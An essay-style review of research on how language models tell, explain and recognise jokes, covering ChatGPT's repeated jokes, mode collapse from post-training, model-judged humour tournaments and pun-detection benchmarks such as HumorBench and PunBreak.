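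When Jentzsch and Kersting asked ChatGPT for jokes on particular topics, it usually kept the question-and-answer form, but the result was not always a joke. In one response, a physics student broke up with a lab partner because there was no chemistry, which works and resembles an existing joke about two teachers. In another, a cat put its paw in the air because it wanted to catch a snowflake, which is not a joke. The researchers had the impression that the further a topic was from familiar jokes, the less likely the response was to contain anything comic. One would expect this if the model had learned the form of a riddle better than it had learned how a pun works.

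### Explaining the jokes and recognising altered ones

In February, the researchers asked ChatGPT to explain why each of the 25 jokes it told most often was funny, and they judged 23 of the explanations valid. It correctly pointed out that "two-tired" sounds like "too tired". Its explanation of the joke about the chicken that crossed the playground to get to the other slide mistakenly brought in a baseball slide and missed the play on "the other side".

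The count of 23 may be slightly too high. ChatGPT explained the tomato joke by saying that the tomato blushed at a nice-looking salad, but most people would say that it had caught the salad getting dressed.

The researchers also asked ChatGPT to explain one of its own failed jokes, in which a cookie goes to the gym "to get a-cookie-dized". The phrase means nothing, but ChatGPT explained it as a pun on "categorized" and added that the cookie was trying to fit into a certain mould. So it could produce a fluent explanation even when there was no joke to explain. This was partly because of the question, "Can you explain why this joke is funny", which assumes that the joke is funny. A polite person might also have made something up. The next section covers later studies that test explanation with fairer questions and better models.

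In their last experiment, Jentzsch and Kersting rewrote the 25 jokes in four ways and asked ChatGPT about each version, "What kind of sentence is that". Set A removed the pun but kept the joke's odd subject, such as a talking banana. It has only 19 items because the other six jokes had no odd subject.

| Set | What the researchers removed | Example | Called a joke | Called possibly funny | No mention of humour |
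|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | Why did the banana go to the doctor? Because it wasn't peeling well. | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| A | The pun | Why did the banana go to the doctor? Because it was sick. | 8 | 1 | 10 |
| B | The pun and the odd subject | Why did the teacher go to the doctor? Because he wasn't feeling well. | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| C | The question form | The banana went to the doctor because it wasn't peeling well. | 9 | 4 | 12 |
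| D | The question form, the pun and usually the odd subject | The chef went to the doctor because he was sick. | 0 | 0 | 25 |

In set B, ChatGPT never mistook a sentence for a joke just because it was phrased as a riddle. When the sentence also had an odd subject, ChatGPT mistook it for a joke 8 times out of 19. For example, it labelled as a joke a sentence about a maths book that was sad because it was a rainy day.

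ChatGPT called only 9 of the 25 sentences in set C jokes, though they still contained their puns. This figure probably understates what ChatGPT could recognise, because the researchers' last category covers any reply that didn't mention humour, not only replies that denied it, and "a declarative sentence" is a correct answer to the question they asked.

Some individual items are more informative than the totals. ChatGPT identified a joke in the statement that skeletons don't fight each other because they don't have the guts, but not in the same statement about schoolboys. This is correct, since "guts" has only one sensible meaning for schoolboys. But the skeleton joke is famous, and Jentzsch and Kersting started from jokes that ChatGPT already told, so their test could not show whether it had registered the double meaning or only recognised the words.

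### Three explanations for the repetition

Jentzsch and Kersting's results fit at least three explanations, and more than one may be true. ChatGPT may have memorised a few popular jokes. It may have had no grasp of humour, which left it able only to repeat old jokes. Or post-training may have narrowed a wider range of jokes to the most typical ones.

Memorisation explains where the jokes came from, and it seems undeniable for the top 25, but it does not explain why there were so few. The internet contains many thousands of jokes, and a model that reproduced them in proportion to how often they appear would presumably tell far more than 25. *What's up with different LLMs generating near-identical answers?* similarly noted in 2025 that models' answers were much less varied than one would expect from web text.

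Models may also rely on memorisation more for puns than for other jokes. They have only indirect evidence of which words sound alike, so a published pun is more likely to work than one they make up.

The essay *Why Can't AI Tell Jokes?* argues that models lack something humour needs. Its writer asked the leading models for ten original jokes each and thought them very bad. One was about an element that exists only on Mondays and belongs on "the weakly table". The essay takes its explanation from the philosopher Toby Ord, who distinguishes extending a known pattern to new cases from extending it in a new direction, which he calls hyperpolation. On this account, models are very good at the first but bad at hyperpolation, which new jokes and new scientific ideas both need.

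I don't think this explains the repetition. A model with no new ideas could still tell a thousand old jokes, or put old patterns to new uses, as the weakly table does. The essay also calls AI superhuman at parody, which is a kind of humour. It cited the lack of AI-driven scientific discoveries as evidence for the same limit, but that evidence no longer holds. In November 2026 AI models proved a statement open since the late 1970s, and the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called the proof, for now, the most important result of the year in his field.

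The post-training explanation is the only one of the three with a worked-out mechanism. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces the narrowing to the people whose preferences developers use for training. Psychologists have long found that people like what is familiar and easy to take in. If raters favour typical text for that reason, a model that learns from their ratings will favour it too. This is called mode collapse, where a model gives the same few answers when many would do.

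The argument starts from a model of what raters reward. If x is a request and y a response, the reward is

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + noise

where r_true is how good the response really is, π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the model gave it before post-training, and α measures the raters' bias towards typical text. Post-training looks for the responses with the highest reward, subject to a penalty, of strength β, for drifting away from the original model. The best solution is

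π\*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

If α is above zero, γ is above 1, and raising the original model's probabilities to that power exaggerates the differences between them. Suppose two jokes are equally good, but the original model told one twice as often as the other. If γ were 5, the finished model would tell the more common joke 2⁵ = 32 times as often. A small preference for familiar answers can therefore cause a lot of repetition, especially with jokes, where many answers are about equally good.

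To check that α is above zero, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from a training dataset. Raters had judged the two answers in each pair equally correct and scored each for overall helpfulness. The estimate of α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which model the researchers used to measure typicality. This supports the theory, but the answers were not jokes, and two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, so some of the raters' apparent preference for typical text may be a preference for better writing.

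To find when the variety disappears, the researchers also had an open model family, Tulu 3, continue poems at successive stages of its training and scored how much the results differed in meaning. The score fell from 45.4 per cent for the original model to 20.8 per cent after training on examples of good answers, and to 10.8 per cent after training on people's preferences. Each stage roughly halved the variety, so preference training cannot be the whole cause. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), however, describes earlier work in which training on examples preserved variety and preference training reduced it. In both accounts, the loss occurs in post-training and preference training causes some of it.

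### Asking for several jokes at once

If post-training only hides a model's variety, a different request might bring some of it back. Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, which asks the model for several answers with a probability for each, such as five jokes about coffee and how likely each one is. They reason that a model asked for one joke returns the most typical one, but that a typical response to a request for a distribution contains many jokes.

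Researchers tested verbalized sampling on ten models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. They took 100 joke topics, such as an octopus, from a Reddit forum for dad jokes and collected 30 jokes per topic with each method. A program then scored how far apart the jokes were in meaning. Across jokes, poems and stories, verbalized sampling gave between 1.6 and 2.1 times as much variety as asking for one answer at a time. The larger models gained more than the smaller ones. Quality fell slightly with the basic version of the method, but less in the larger models.

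Thirty annotators also rated how different pairs of jokes were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). The average rating was 1.83 when the model wrote one joke per request and 3.01 with verbalized sampling.

Most of this gain came from asking for a list, not from the probabilities. A plain request for a list of jokes averaged 2.93, which accounts for 1.10 points of the 1.18-point improvement. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also found that verbalized sampling did about as well as asking for many answers at once, or slightly worse, though it tested questions with many correct answers instead of jokes. With GPT-4o, for example, a plain request for up to 100 answers scored 92.8 per cent on coverage, and the probability version scored 87.2.

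ChatGPT's successors can produce many more jokes than they tell when someone asks for one, so they don't repeat themselves for lack of other jokes. This is weaker evidence that post-training causes the repetition. When a model writes a list, its earlier jokes are in its context and it can avoid them, which it can't do if each request starts a new conversation. Asking for a list would therefore reduce repetition whatever the cause. The more varied jokes also aren't necessarily more original. Thirty different octopus jokes might all be old ones, and Zhang and colleagues did not check.

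### Repetition in 2025 and 2026

*What's up with different LLMs generating near-identical answers?* describes a test from the spring of 2025 in which OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were each asked for a funny joke. All three told the one about atoms, which was fourth on the ChatGPT list of 2023. When each was asked for five more, only the joke about the skeletons without guts came from more than one model. The overlap seems to be mostly limited to the first joke.

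Axios' *AI asks* (2025) reports that in November 2025 a journalist asked five assistants for the funniest joke they knew. None of the replies was on the 2023 list. Claude and Meta AI told the same joke, in which a man asks a librarian for books on Pavlov's dogs and Schrödinger's cat. ChatGPT told one about a neutron in a bar. These were single requests, so they don't show how often each assistant would have repeated itself, but they suggest that asking for the funniest joke instead of any joke changes which old joke an assistant tells.

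More systematic work finds the same habit. *Persona Generators* (2026) describes a method for inventing varied characters for a model to play, with comedy writing as one of the tests. With standard prompts, the jokes clustered around skeletons, atoms, a snail that walks into a car dealership and somebody called Old Man Hemlock. The jokes varied much more when the model wrote as characters produced by the best version of the method.

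Models also repeat themselves outside jokes. When Zhang and colleagues asked a model for stories beginning "Without a goodbye", it kept writing about a woman called Elara who had vanished from her side of the bed. *PRISM* (2026) treats mode collapse as a current problem in post-trained models, and one that matters in practice because a model that returns to the same answers seldom finds its rarer and better ones. The same would be true of comedy, since comedians usually write many jokes to find a good one.

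*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports an odder failure. The experimenters told a model how often to give each answer to a question, such as 30 per cent for one and 70 per cent for another, and then asked it 200 times. For every target, the model gave a single answer in more than 94 per cent of its replies. Changing the instructions could change which answer it gave, but never produced the mixture. This is roughly the reverse of Polanyi's remark that we can know more than we can tell, because the model could describe the right mixture of answers but could not produce it.

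None of these works repeats the 2023 test of a thousand joke requests on a current model, so they don't show whether the set of repeated jokes would now be larger or smaller than 13.

Models avoid their stock jokes when asked to joke about unusual subjects. *RAGthoven at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026) describes a humour-writing competition entry that gave three models the headline "How the EU botched its attempt to regulate AI". GPT-5 wrote about a website for the new rules that won't load until visitors prove they are not robots, so only the robot gets in. Gemini 3 Pro wrote that the robot uprising was on hold because the killbots had to click "Accept All Cookies" before firing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the plan had collapsed so completely that an algorithm must have ghost-written it as a joke.

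The cookie joke seems to me by far the best of the three. Complaints about European cookie notices are old, but attaching one to a killbot creates an incongruity and a resolution that fit this headline and few others. ChatGPT's 2023 attempt at a joke about machine learning, in which the algorithm crosses the road to get to the other side of the training data, does not fit its subject in this way.

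### How people and judge models rate the jokes

People sometimes prefer a model's jokes to human ones. Axios describes a 2024 study from the University of Southern California in which nearly 70 per cent of participants rated ChatGPT's jokes funnier than human ones and about 25 per cent preferred the human ones. Axios also mentions research in which GPT-4o did better than people at humour in text, though not at humour about images. Much depends on who wrote the human jokes, since members of the public who have to be funny on demand are easier to beat than professionals.

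Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers increasingly use other models as judges. Ajayi and Mitra (2026) ran a tournament this way in *HumorRank*. Nine models each wrote a joke for 700 prompts, 300 of them news headlines and the rest a mixture that included everyday situations and quotations. For every prompt, a judge model compared every pair of jokes, making 25,200 comparisons in all. The judge picked the funnier joke in each pair and labelled how it worked and why the other failed, using categories based on a linguistic theory of jokes.

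Ajayi and Mitra turned the results into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from their wins and losses. If two models have ratings Rᵢ and Rⱼ, the first should win with probability

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

GPT-5 came first on both sets of prompts and won 84 per cent of its comparisons. On the mixed prompts it had a rating of 1,314.7, and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came second with 1,242.0. The rating formula gives GPT-5 about a 60 per cent chance of winning a comparison with Kimi K2. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, came last and won about 6 per cent of its comparisons.

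A model of the same small size, HumorGen-7B, came third on the mixed prompts, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ajayi and Mitra had trained it specially for humour, which suggests that size matters less than training, but I would treat the result with a little caution because the model is their own. The jokes in *HumorGen* (2026) are uneven. Given a headline about Ethiopian police stations without officers, one version of the model came up with "vending machines for justice", a decent idea, then spoiled it with a muddled line about waiting at a government office.

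The judge in the main tournament was Llama 3.3 70B, which also competed and came eighth out of nine. It may still be a good judge, since judging jokes and writing them are different skills. A second judge, Qwen 2.5 72B, agreed with its choice in about 83 per cent of the comparisons and produced nearly the same ranking.

Three people also judged 90 pairs of jokes without knowing which model had written them. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, their agreement was 0.416, and it was 0.432 when the Llama judge was added to the group. The judge therefore agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, but agreement was not high in either case. The researchers had chosen pairs in which both jokes were funny, which makes agreement harder. A later section covers how well models choose between jokes.

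Other judges might have ranked the jokes differently. Ajayi and Mitra found that no model judged humour reliably by default, and that some favoured jokes by models from their own family. *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (2025) reports ratings of answers in oogiri, a Japanese game in which players improvise funny replies to a prompt. On one scale, GPT-4.1 gave Claude Sonnet 4's answers an average of 1.83, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same answers 0.94, and Claude Sonnet 4 gave them 1.97.

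HumorRank included no human comedians, so GPT-5's first place shows only that its jokes beat those of the other eight models. All nine are well behind the best models of December 2026. The judge cited cliché more than any other fault in GPT-5's losing jokes, and cited it in half of Llama 3.3 70B's. So even when given a fresh headline, the models often used familiar ideas, if not familiar jokes.

### The claim that Anthropic staff had "solved" humour

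*Eggheads at Anthropic Said They Used Claude to "Solve" Humor* (Landymore, 2026), an article on the news site Futurism, reports a much stronger claim. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had recently resigned from Anthropic over AI safety, told New York Magazine that when he joined, colleagues had a Slack channel with a version of Claude they had trained for humour. He said they told him, "Yeah, we solved humor," and he replied that they clearly had not.

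This is very weak evidence that anyone has solved humour. It is one person's memory of an office chat, that person disagreed at the time, and the article gives no jokes, ratings or test. It also doesn't say which version of Claude this was or how the staff had trained it. The staff may not even have meant the claim. A pleased engineer might write "We solved humor" in a chat channel as a joke and, as is usual with irony, a reader can't tell from the words alone. Landymore takes the remark as sincere, and so, apparently, did Coxon, who was there.

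The anecdote suggests that people at Anthropic thought it worthwhile to train a model specially for humour, as Ajayi and Mitra did. If ordinary post-training narrows the range of a model's jokes, training that rewards funny ones might widen it again, or might lead the model to repeat a different set. Asking such a model for a thousand jokes could show which happens.

### What repetition can show

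A count like Jentzsch and Kersting's measures what a model tends to say in response to a particular request. The model may be able to do much more, as the lists, the invented characters and the headlines show. The 1,008 jokes therefore establish a minimum for ChatGPT's abilities in 2023, but not the maximum.

Most people would also do badly on the test. Jentzsch and Kersting point out that we rarely invent jokes on the spot and mostly tell ones we have heard. A man might tell every taxi driver the same joke, but each driver would hear it only once. ChatGPT was in a similar position, because each request came in a new conversation and it had no record of the others. We would learn little from the taxi rides about the man's sense of humour, and could not conclude that he had none.

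For the same reason, a repeated joke is almost no evidence about whether a model's puns have a common cause. Altered jokes are better evidence. ChatGPT's joke about putting money in a blender to make time fly suggests that in this case it was joining pieces of jokes without keeping track of why they worked. A later model's joke about killbots with cookie notices suggests that it was doing something better.

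Repetition bears on one kind of tacit knowledge, the sense of when a joke is stale. A person who has heard the atoms joke many times will usually guess that everybody else has too, and will stop telling it. Pretraining pushes a model towards the jokes it has seen most often, and raters who prefer familiar jokes push it further the same way. The model may still have learned a sense of staleness from people complaining online about old jokes. A thousand requests for any joke don't test for that sense, but asking for a joke the listener is unlikely to know would.

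## Explaining jokes and detecting sentences that only look like jokes

A model that keeps telling the same joke may still understand it. Researchers test this by asking models to explain jokes written by people, or to distinguish jokes from sentences that only look like jokes. The best models of 2024 and 2025 explained simple puns well, but they also mistook most deliberately ruined puns for real ones. Later models do better on some tests.

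Asking a model to explain jokes or to detect sentences that only look like jokes doesn't measure tacit knowledge directly, because the model may repeat an explanation it has read, or accept a pun that no longer works only because it resembles a real one.

### Explaining puns and topical jokes

The 25 jokes that ChatGPT explained for Jentzsch and Kersting were nearly all puns. Loakman, Thorne and Lin (2025), in *Comparing Apples to Oranges*, used a wider range of 600 jokes, with 150 of each of four types:

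- **Homographic puns** use one spelling with two meanings, such as "croaked" for speaking hoarsely and for dying.
- **Heterographic puns** use two spellings that sound alike. Somebody who has swallowed food colouring feels they have "dyed a little inside".
- **Non-topical jokes** from the website Reddit need only common knowledge. One asks what to call a book club that has been stuck on one book for years, and the answer is "Church."
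- **Topical jokes** from Reddit depend on particular people or events. One advises mourners at Stan Lee's funeral to stay on after the ceremony, which makes sense only to someone who connects Lee with the Marvel films and knows that those films have extra scenes after the credits.

The researchers asked eight models to explain each joke in about 100 words, which produced 4,800 explanations. The models were larger and smaller versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1. One of the researchers, who has degrees in linguistics, spent about 40 hours scoring the explanations from 0 to 5 for accuracy and for completeness. An explanation counted as good if it scored at least 4 on both scales. Two students regraded 320 explanations and agreed with the main grader about 80 per cent of the time on whether an explanation was good.

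GPT-4o did best, but no model reliably explained all four types of joke. The models lost more marks for leaving things out than for getting things wrong. Loakman and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate how much joke type and model size affected the odds of a good explanation. A coefficient of β multiplies those odds by e^β.

| Feature | β | Odds of a good explanation multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
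| Larger version of the model | 1.707 | 5.5 |
| Homographic pun | 0.583 | 1.8 |
| Non-topical Reddit joke | −0.511 | 0.60 |
| Topical Reddit joke | −0.574 | 0.56 |

Heterographic puns have no coefficient, so they are presumably the baseline for the other types. Topical jokes were the hardest, as the researchers had predicted, but only slightly harder than the other Reddit jokes. Model size mattered far more than joke type.

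One topical joke shows why size might matter. In the joke, Tide, an American detergent brand, can afford a Super Bowl advertisement because it has found a new market in teenage snack food. In 2018 teenagers on the internet were daring one another to eat Tide's laundry capsules, which are poisonous. To explain the joke, one has to recall the dare, know that Super Bowl advertisements are expensive, and see that the joke treats a health scare as a sales success.

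The larger versions of GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama all mentioned the dare. The smaller Gemini and Llama attributed the humour to absurdity, and the smaller GPT-4o explained the joke by saying that teenagers are messy eaters, which increased sales of detergent. This explanation is wrong, but it is a sensible guess for anyone who has never heard of the dare. The mistake seems to come less from lacking a sense of humour than from not knowing about the dare, which anybody could look up.

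Heterographic puns caused a different kind of mistake. The models often claimed that two words sounded alike when they did not.

People posted the Reddit jokes between 2008 and 2019, so most of them were probably in the models' training data. Loakman and colleagues think the data contained far fewer explanations, because people seldom ask for an explanation of a popular joke, and a check of some of the jokes turned up few. So the models were probably not reproducing whole explanations. For puns, however, a model hardly needs to have seen an explanation, because it can find the word with two meanings and put it into the standard form of an explanation.

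### Cartoon captions

The New Yorker runs a weekly contest in which it prints a cartoon without a caption and readers submit their own. In 2023 Jack Hessel and colleagues turned the contest into three tests for models: matching a caption to its cartoon, ranking captions by how funny they are, and explaining the joke.

Some people are much better at matching than others. *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist* (2026) describes a comparison in which an expert captionist made no mistakes and non-experts did much worse. OpenAI's o3 was the best of the models.

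Narad, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Which LLMs Get the Joke?*, thought that ranking captions tests both whether a model understands a joke and whether it shares the audience's taste. Their test, HumorBench, covers only understanding. It has about 300 cartoons with captions, taken from the contest's finalists and the cartoon library Cartoonstock. The models read a description of each cartoon instead of looking at it, which removes a difficulty. Xiaoyu Tong of the University of Amsterdam found with 1,000 New Yorker cartoons that leading AI systems often struggled to combine the picture with the words.

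For each cartoon, the researchers listed one to three facts that any correct explanation must mention. In one cartoon, a man in a suit gives a speech in a forest while animals watch, and the caption is "As a weasel, I need your vote." An explanation has to mention that people call politicians weasels and that the caption uses the word in both senses. The list had 499 facts. A former chief cartoon editor of the New Yorker looked at 30 entries and thought them all fair.

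GPT-4o then checked each explanation against the list. Its verdicts matched human experts' verdicts in 92 per cent of 300 cases. It passed about 15 per cent of the answers the experts had failed and failed under 7 per cent of those they had passed, so the published scores are probably a little high.

OpenAI's o3 mentioned 87.5 per cent of the required facts, and the next-best models about 80 per cent. On the 100 facts that models missed most often, o3 scored about 60 per cent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 54 and GPT-4o 43. These scores are low partly because the researchers chose facts that models had missed. All of these models date from spring 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would presumably do better.

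Some of the missed facts suggest that the models did not get the joke. In one cartoon, an upset elf at a laptop says of a message, "It's from Santa, and it goes way, way beyond jolly." None of the models explained that Santa is a boss making an improper advance to an employee.

Models may have left out other required facts because they seemed too obvious to state. In one cartoon, a bald man sits contentedly on a giant egg while two women look on, and one of them says, "I don't know how to tell him it's not his." The required fact is that the man should already know this, because humans don't lay eggs. Only 27 per cent of the models' answers included it. The models surely knew that humans don't lay eggs, and many people explaining the cartoon would leave it out too. The score therefore depends partly on how much a model spells out, which is a problem for a study of tacit knowledge because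 people may leave unsaid what they know best.

### Why training in science helps

Models that do well on science questions also tend to do well on HumorBench. Its rank correlation with GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, was 0.74, where 1 would mean that both tests put the models in the same order. With ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, the correlation was 0.94 after Narad and colleagues left out OpenAI's o-series, because some of its reported scores came from versions tuned for those puzzles. A ranking of six models would also produce 0.94 if two neighbours swapped places, so the figure depends on few cases. Such correlations are also expected because larger and better-trained models usually do better on most tests.

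A comparison between related models is better evidence. DeepSeek made R1-Zero by training its V3 model further on problems in science, mathematics and similar subjects. On the 100 hardest facts, R1-Zero scored 51 per cent and V3 scored 40. Microsoft's Phi-4 also improved after training on mathematics and code.

Part of that gain may come from longer responses, which have more chances to mention a required fact. R1-Zero and the retrained Phi-4 print their working along with the answer. The researchers kept only the last 1,000 tokens (word pieces) of each response, but that still leaves room for several times the 200 words the instructions allowed. DeepSeek's R1, which has the same underlying design, also beat V3, by 79.8 per cent to 72.2, but its training was not confined to science.

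If the gain is real, it probably doesn't come from new knowledge about jokes, since maths problems contain few. The model must have learned in pretraining that people call politicians weasels. Training on maths problems may have taught it to try one reading, notice that something doesn't fit, and look for another, which is close to the account of humour as incongruity followed by resolution. In one of the hard cartoons, a giant hand reaches through a doctor's door, and the doctor remarks that the patient's cholesterol is "through the roof". A reader who takes the phrase only as a figure of speech has to go back to the picture to get the joke.

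Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 80.4 to 83.6 per cent when it could reason a little before answering, but fell when the researchers allowed it more reasoning.

Explaining a caption seems to be largely about solving a verbal puzzle, which is a different skill from that of the witty person Ryle describes. Narad and colleagues deliberately left funniness out of their test, so a model could get full marks without any idea which captions were worth sending in.

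### How the question sways the answer

A model can explain a joke well and still be poor at distinguishing jokes from other sentences. In an early study of this, *A good pun is its own reword*, Xu, Yuan and colleagues (2024) gave eight models 1,457 puns along with sentences without puns, mostly proverbs and other jokes. They asked each question in two forms, one slightly favouring the answer "pun" and the other "non-pun".

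The wording of the question had a large effect on the weaker models. Mistral-7B recognised 87 per cent of the homographic puns when the wording favoured the answer "pun" and 33 per cent when it favoured "not a pun". GPT-4-Turbo's results differed by less than one percentage point. But it rejected only 63 per cent of the sentences without a pun in the homographic set. Giving it a definition of a pun and six examples raised this to 76 per cent.

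The same study examined explanations of heterographic puns, in which the reader has to supply a word that sounds like one in the sentence, such as "piece" in "look here for the missing peace". People named the missing word in 97 per cent of their explanations. GPT-4-Turbo, the best model in 2024, named it in 90 per cent, GPT-3.5 in 55 per cent, and the small Llama 2 in 11 per cent.

### Puns with one word changed

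Zangari and Marcuzzo (2025), in *Pun Unintended*, suspected that models were recognising puns by their outward form. Seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, averaged above 83 per cent accuracy on existing tests. But many of the puns in those tests followed a few patterns, such as "Old bankers never die, they just lose interest". In the test portion of one widely used collection, 173 sentences followed one of six such patterns and 171 of them were puns, so a model could have got nearly all of these right from the pattern alone.

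To remove this advantage, they built PunnyPattern, which has 100 puns and 100 ordinary sentences for each pattern. One of the puns is "I used to be a comedian, but my life became a joke", and its ordinary partner ends with "chaotic" instead. They report that average accuracy fell by 15 per cent, but their figures for each model's best prompt imply a fall of about nine points, from 86 per cent to 76. Most of the new errors were false alarms. When GPT-4o called a sentence a pun, it was right 98 per cent of the time on the ordinary test and 80 per cent on PunnyPattern.

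Their other collection, PunBreak, was much harder. They replaced the important word in each of 200 puns in four ways. One original is "Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon." The pun works only because dragons belong in fairy tales and "dragon" sounds like "drag on", which is what long tales do. The table shows how each replacement ruins it, and how often two models rejected sentences altered in the same way.

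| Replacement for "dragon" | Why the pun fails | GPT-4o rejected | DeepSeek-R1 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| wyvern | It is a similar creature, but it doesn't sound like "drag on" | 37.3% | 25.5% |
| prolong | It means much the same as "drag on", but there is no creature | 58.7% | 35.3% |
| brag gone | It sounds a little like "drag on", but it means nothing | 32.5% | 10.5% |
| tick | It has neither the sound nor the creature | 57.5% | 41.8% |

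GPT-4o was the best of the seven models, but it did worse than chance on sentences like the one about the wyvern. It rejected 99 per cent of a set of unrelated ordinary sentences, so it was not simply calling everything a pun. Zangari and Marcuzzo put the fall in accuracy on PunBreak at 50 per cent.

When a model classified a sentence as a pun, the researchers also asked it for the two words involved. They gave 2 points for naming both, 1 for naming one, and none if it missed the pun. GPT-4o averaged about 1.5, and only three of the seven models named the right words more than 70 per cent of the time. Scores were lower on puns the researchers had collected or written themselves than on those from the widely used collection.

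Five native English speakers then examined 80 of the mistaken answers from each of three models. Of GPT-4o's 80 answers, 66 proposed a meaning that nothing in the sentence supported, and 50 paired words that neither sounded nor looked alike. One model took the wyvern sentence as a play on "wizen", to become dry and shrivelled, though the sentence mentions nothing that could shrivel.

Another altered sentence concerned a crow in a telephone booth that had no money and "had to make a collect squawk". The proposed pair of words was "squawk" and "call", which suit the scene but don't sound alike. Su, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PunGraph*, measure how alike two words sound with the formula

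S = 1 − d / m

where d is the number of sounds one must add, remove or change to turn one word into the other, and m is the number of sounds in the longer word. "Hare" and "hair" score 1. "Squawk" has five sounds and "call" has three, and turning one into the other takes three changes, so they score 1 − 3/5 = 0.4.

Su and colleagues asked a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to supply the missing word in real heterographic puns. Most of its wrong answers scored low on similarity of sound. Small models improved when the researchers gave them a list of similar-sounding words from a pronunciation dictionary, the kind of help JAPE-1 had.

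Models that can hear a pun still have trouble locating the pun word. *Words at Play* (2026) tests models on spoken puns. Fewer than 10 per cent of the pun words came in the first 60 per cent of the sentence, but most models placed more than 20 per cent of their guesses there.

### Whether people would accept the broken puns

Zangari and Marcuzzo gave people a different task. They told five native speakers that an AI had wrongly classified the sentences as puns, and asked them to judge how wrong it was. The researchers also tried asking whether a sentence contained an accidental pun, but dropped the question because the answers were too inconsistent.

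Without a human comparison group, the results show that the models disagreed with the researchers' labels, but not that they did worse than people would. Some of the labels are debatable. In one altered riddle, frogs are happy because "They eat whatever feather them", and even with those instructions an annotator rated it 2 out of 5 as a pun. The label for "Brag gone" is also doubtful, because many real puns rely on words that only sound similar, and a reader who heard "drag on" in it might reasonably call it a bad pun.

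The sentences ending in "tick" and "prolong" are harder to defend as puns. Few people would find a pun in "Long fairy tales have a tendency to prolong", yet DeepSeek-R1 accepted about two-thirds of the sentences altered in that way. Testing people on PunBreak would probably narrow the gap between them and the models, but not close it.

Models can be fooled in more than one way, however. GPT-4o accepted "German sausage jokes are just the sausage" as a pun and gave the second word as "the wurst", which the alteration had removed. A person who knew the original joke might also recognise it in the altered sentence. The answer is wrong by the rules of the test, but it shows some knowledge of the pun. The "wizen" answer shows none, because the model accepted a sentence that was built like a pun and then invented a reason.

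In Davies's terms, a mechanism that responds to puns as puns should stop responding when the link of sound or meaning is removed. The false alarms suggest that a model's "yes" often came from something else, such as the shape of the sentence or a memory of the original. Zangari and Marcuzzo accept that the models had probably been trained on many of the puns, and suspect that post-training makes models too ready to give the answer a question seems to imply. To tell whether a model is relying on memory or on the shape of the sentence, an experimenter would need new puns, versions of them with the link removed, and a group of people who didn't know which were which.

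### Newer models and newly written wordplay

In *I See What You Did There*, Xu, Sheng and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on models newer than GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, using pictures with captions. One shows two pears holding hands above the words "We make a great pear". The altered version replaces the pears with apples and changes the caption to match, which removes the play on "pair". The set has 445 puns and 890 altered versions.

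The table gives the results for puns on sound. In the plain task, the model only had to say whether the picture and caption made a pun. In the explanation task, it also had to name the words and their meanings.

| Model | Puns accepted, plain | Altered versions rejected, plain | Puns accepted, explaining | Altered versions rejected, explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 93.3% | 37.9% | 79.4% | 91.0% |
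| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.9% | 26.8% | 96.9% | 68.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 13.4% | 96.9% | 35.3% |

With a plain question, the newer models still accepted most of the altered versions. The question's wording still mattered too. GPT-5.1 rejected 38 per cent of the altered versions with the plain question and 58 per cent when the question leaned towards "not a pun". When it had to spell out the pun, it rejected nearly all of them, but it also missed more real puns. So GPT-5.1 could tell the difference, but its yes-or-no answers didn't show it.

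The models judged puns more accurately when they had to spell out the parts, which suggests that they relied more on explicit working than on anything like a feel for puns. Tacit knowledge usually shows the opposite pattern. A person with a feel for puns notices at once that the apples don't work and may need a moment to explain why.

The evidence most favourable to the models comes from Chinese. A xiehouyu is a two-part saying. The speaker may give only the first part and leave the listener to work out the second. "Confucius moving house" leads to "nothing but books", since a scholar owns little else. The words for "books" and "lose" are both pronounced *shū*, so the saying means that someone keeps losing.

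Hu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization*, had linguistics students write new sayings of this kind, kept the 243 that worked, and compared them with rare old ones from a dictionary. More than 100 native speakers and a range of models had to choose the right meaning from four options, so guessing would score 25 per cent. A model that relies on memory should do much worse on the new sayings than on the old.

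| | Rare old sayings | New sayings |
|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 71.5% | 68.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 95.8% | 64.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.1% | 83.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.4% | 92.6% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 31 points lower on the new sayings than on the old ones, so it had apparently memorised many of the old ones. It still did nearly as well as native speakers on the new sayings. Gemini 3.1 Pro did equally well on both and beat the native speakers by 24 points on the new ones. Nobody could have explained the new sayings online before the students wrote them, so Gemini's result on them can't come from remembered explanations.

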